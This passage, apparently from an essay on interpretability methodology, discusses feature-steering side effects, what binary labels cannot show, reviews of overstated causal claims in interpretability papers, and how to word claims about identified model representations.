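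They then steered two features at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum, and compared the change in log-odds with the sum of the two separate changes. The R² between the two was at least 0.98 in every setting. Side effects therefore don't require features to interact, since each feature can move several concepts by itself while the effects simply add. (An R² this high leaves room for small interactions, because the large differences between weak and strong steering dominate it.)

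These results are good evidence that a feature that detects one concept in the input needn't control only that concept in the output. They don't contradict any identifiability theorem, because low completeness means that the codes weren't identified elementwise, and such theorems are about how a code relates to the latent variables, not what later layers do with it. The selectivity test also pushed features far beyond their observed range, where no guarantee applies, so gentler steering might have fewer side effects, but a claim of selective control would still require measuring it.

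### What binary labels can't show

Mueller and colleagues turned every concept into yes-or-no labels before computing the MCC. Such labels can't show whether a feature's intermediate values mean anything. For example, randomly shuffling a feature's values among the sentences with positive sentiment, and separately among the remaining sentences, would leave its correlation with the sentiment label unchanged.

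Shuffling the feature's values within each label group would destroy any tendency there for stronger values to go with more positive sentences. But each group keeps the same set of values, so the feature's correlation with the label, its AUROC and the accuracy of any threshold don't change. A feature can therefore score very well on binary labels whether its values above the threshold track the strength of the sentiment, the length of the sentence or nothing at all.

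Testing the order requires at least three levels. The grammar's sentiment labels have three, so one could check whether neutral sentences tend to fall between negative and positive ones. Splitting the concept into separate yes-or-no labels, however, discards the order. Testing the spacing requires measured quantities, such as dates or heights. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only categorical concepts and suggest continuous ones for future work.

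### How researchers word their claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often claims are worded more strongly than the method supports. They used Judea Pearl's ladder of causal evidence, whose levels, from lowest to highest, are association, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. A probe gives evidence of association, and steering gives evidence about interventions. They coded "correlates with" as a claim of association, "causally affects" as a claim about interventions, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims.

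By this measure, the wording was stronger than the method supported in 53.5% of claims (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung in 41.1% of claims and two rungs in 12.4%. Excusing claims whose gap rested only on a conventional verb or the word "the" lowered the rate to 47.0%.

The figure is only as reliable as the coding behind it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original annotations under human oversight, and 16% of the 43 claims checked against the papers had to be corrected. When seven models repeated the classification with a fixed prompt, the share they classed as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. Their agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 set in advance. The coding scheme also conflicts with the checklist that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues offer to authors, which lists "X encodes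 Y" as a claim of association. If they had coded it that way in the review, "the model encodes sentiment" would have been an acceptable description of a probe's success.

Lin and Liu examined whether papers that make causal claims state the assumptions behind them. One coder read ten papers, chosen to span several methods. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six partly discussed them. Five treated a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it established the causal claim, and three more partly did so.

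Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This result adds little, because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely mention a section in the main text. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of an assumption. The coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

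The two reviews make it plausible that overstated claims and unstated assumptions are common, but neither used a random sample, so we can't estimate how common from them. They also graded causal language but not scale. "Raising the feature's value makes the text more formal" and "doubling the feature's value makes the text twice as formal" are on the same rung of the ladder because both are claims about interventions, but only the second needs more than an ordering. A checklist based on the ladder therefore also needs an entry for the transformations of the code that would leave the claim true.

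### If the method works, why ask for a theorem?

Many practitioners would say that none of this matters if a method works. In a 2025 essay that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues discuss, Neel Nanda and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should choose tasks where success would bring them closer to an important goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks.

The pragmatist has good reasons for this view. The theorems rest on assumptions, such as smooth densities or a linear decoder, that we can't fully check in a language model, while a probe's errors are easy to count. The probes for Gemini needed labelled prompts and a threshold, but no theory of what their scores measure. Mueller and colleagues' results also support this view, since good identification scores didn't predict selective steering, and the steering test revealed the problem.

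Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Suppose every formal text in a test set is long and every informal one is short. A probe that detects length will pass the test as easily as one that detects formality, but it will fail on a short formal note. The test can't show which property a probe detects, so it can't predict how the probe will do on texts where length and formality don't match. As real examples of failed transfer, Joshi and colleagues cite probes on sparse-autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data, and edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone paraphrases the question.

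Researchers can use identifiability theory to determine which variation the data must contain. The sparse shift method, for example, requires some pairs of texts in which formality changes but length doesn't. They can check for such pairs before deploying anything.

An identifiability theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer to new data. The new data can violate the theorem's assumptions, and the theorem doesn't cover every part of a working system. For example, testing showed that averaging scores made one Gemini probe fail on long prompts, which nobody could have predicted from a result about latent variables.

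The pragmatic approach seems right for decisions about cases like those already tested, provided that the report limits its claims to such cases. It can say "the probe caught 91% of attacks on prompts of this kind" without relying on an identification theorem. Claims about untested conditions need an argument for why the result should carry over, and identification can be part of that argument. Claims about amounts also need a scale, which even repeated success at a classification task can't supply.

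### Four claims, reworded

Suppose a code is identified elementwise, coordinate 12 corresponds to formality and coordinate 40 to politeness, and both vary continuously over an interval. One labelled pair of texts for each coordinate has shown that higher values mean more formal text for coordinate 12 and more polite text for coordinate 40.

A researcher might write, "A linear probe on coordinate 12 predicts formality ratings with an R² of 0.84, so the model represents formality on a linear scale." The probe would have the same R² if the coordinate were the cube of the rating and the ratings were spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the score doesn't support the conclusion. The researcher could instead write, "Of any two texts, the one with the higher value on coordinate 12 is more formal," and test this directly with a Spearman correlation between the coordinate and the ratings.

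For steering, the researcher can say, "From any starting text, adding more to coordinate 12 makes the text more formal, as long as the code stays within its observed range. Setting the coordinate to its value in a particular letter makes the text as formal as that letter." It would be an overstatement to say, for example, "Doubling the steering strength doubles the increase in formality." The supported claims describe changing the code while every other coordinate stays fixed. If the researcher adds a vector to the activation instead, the report also needs evidence that the vector changes only coordinate 12.

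Elementwise identification supports the claim "Changing coordinates 12 and 40 together makes the text as formal as changing 12 alone would, and as polite as changing 40 alone would." It supplies no common unit for adding formality to politeness, so it does not support the claim "The formality and politeness vectors add up, so using both makes the text five units more courteous." Finding out whether the reader's overall impression of courtesy is a sum of the two requires a separate test of their joint effect.

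If coordinate 12 represents formality and is above zero in 30% of the texts in a collection, a researcher can call those texts "the 30% most formal in this collection." The claim "Formality is active in 30% of texts" depends on the choice of coordinate map, because a different map would move the zero and change the percentage.
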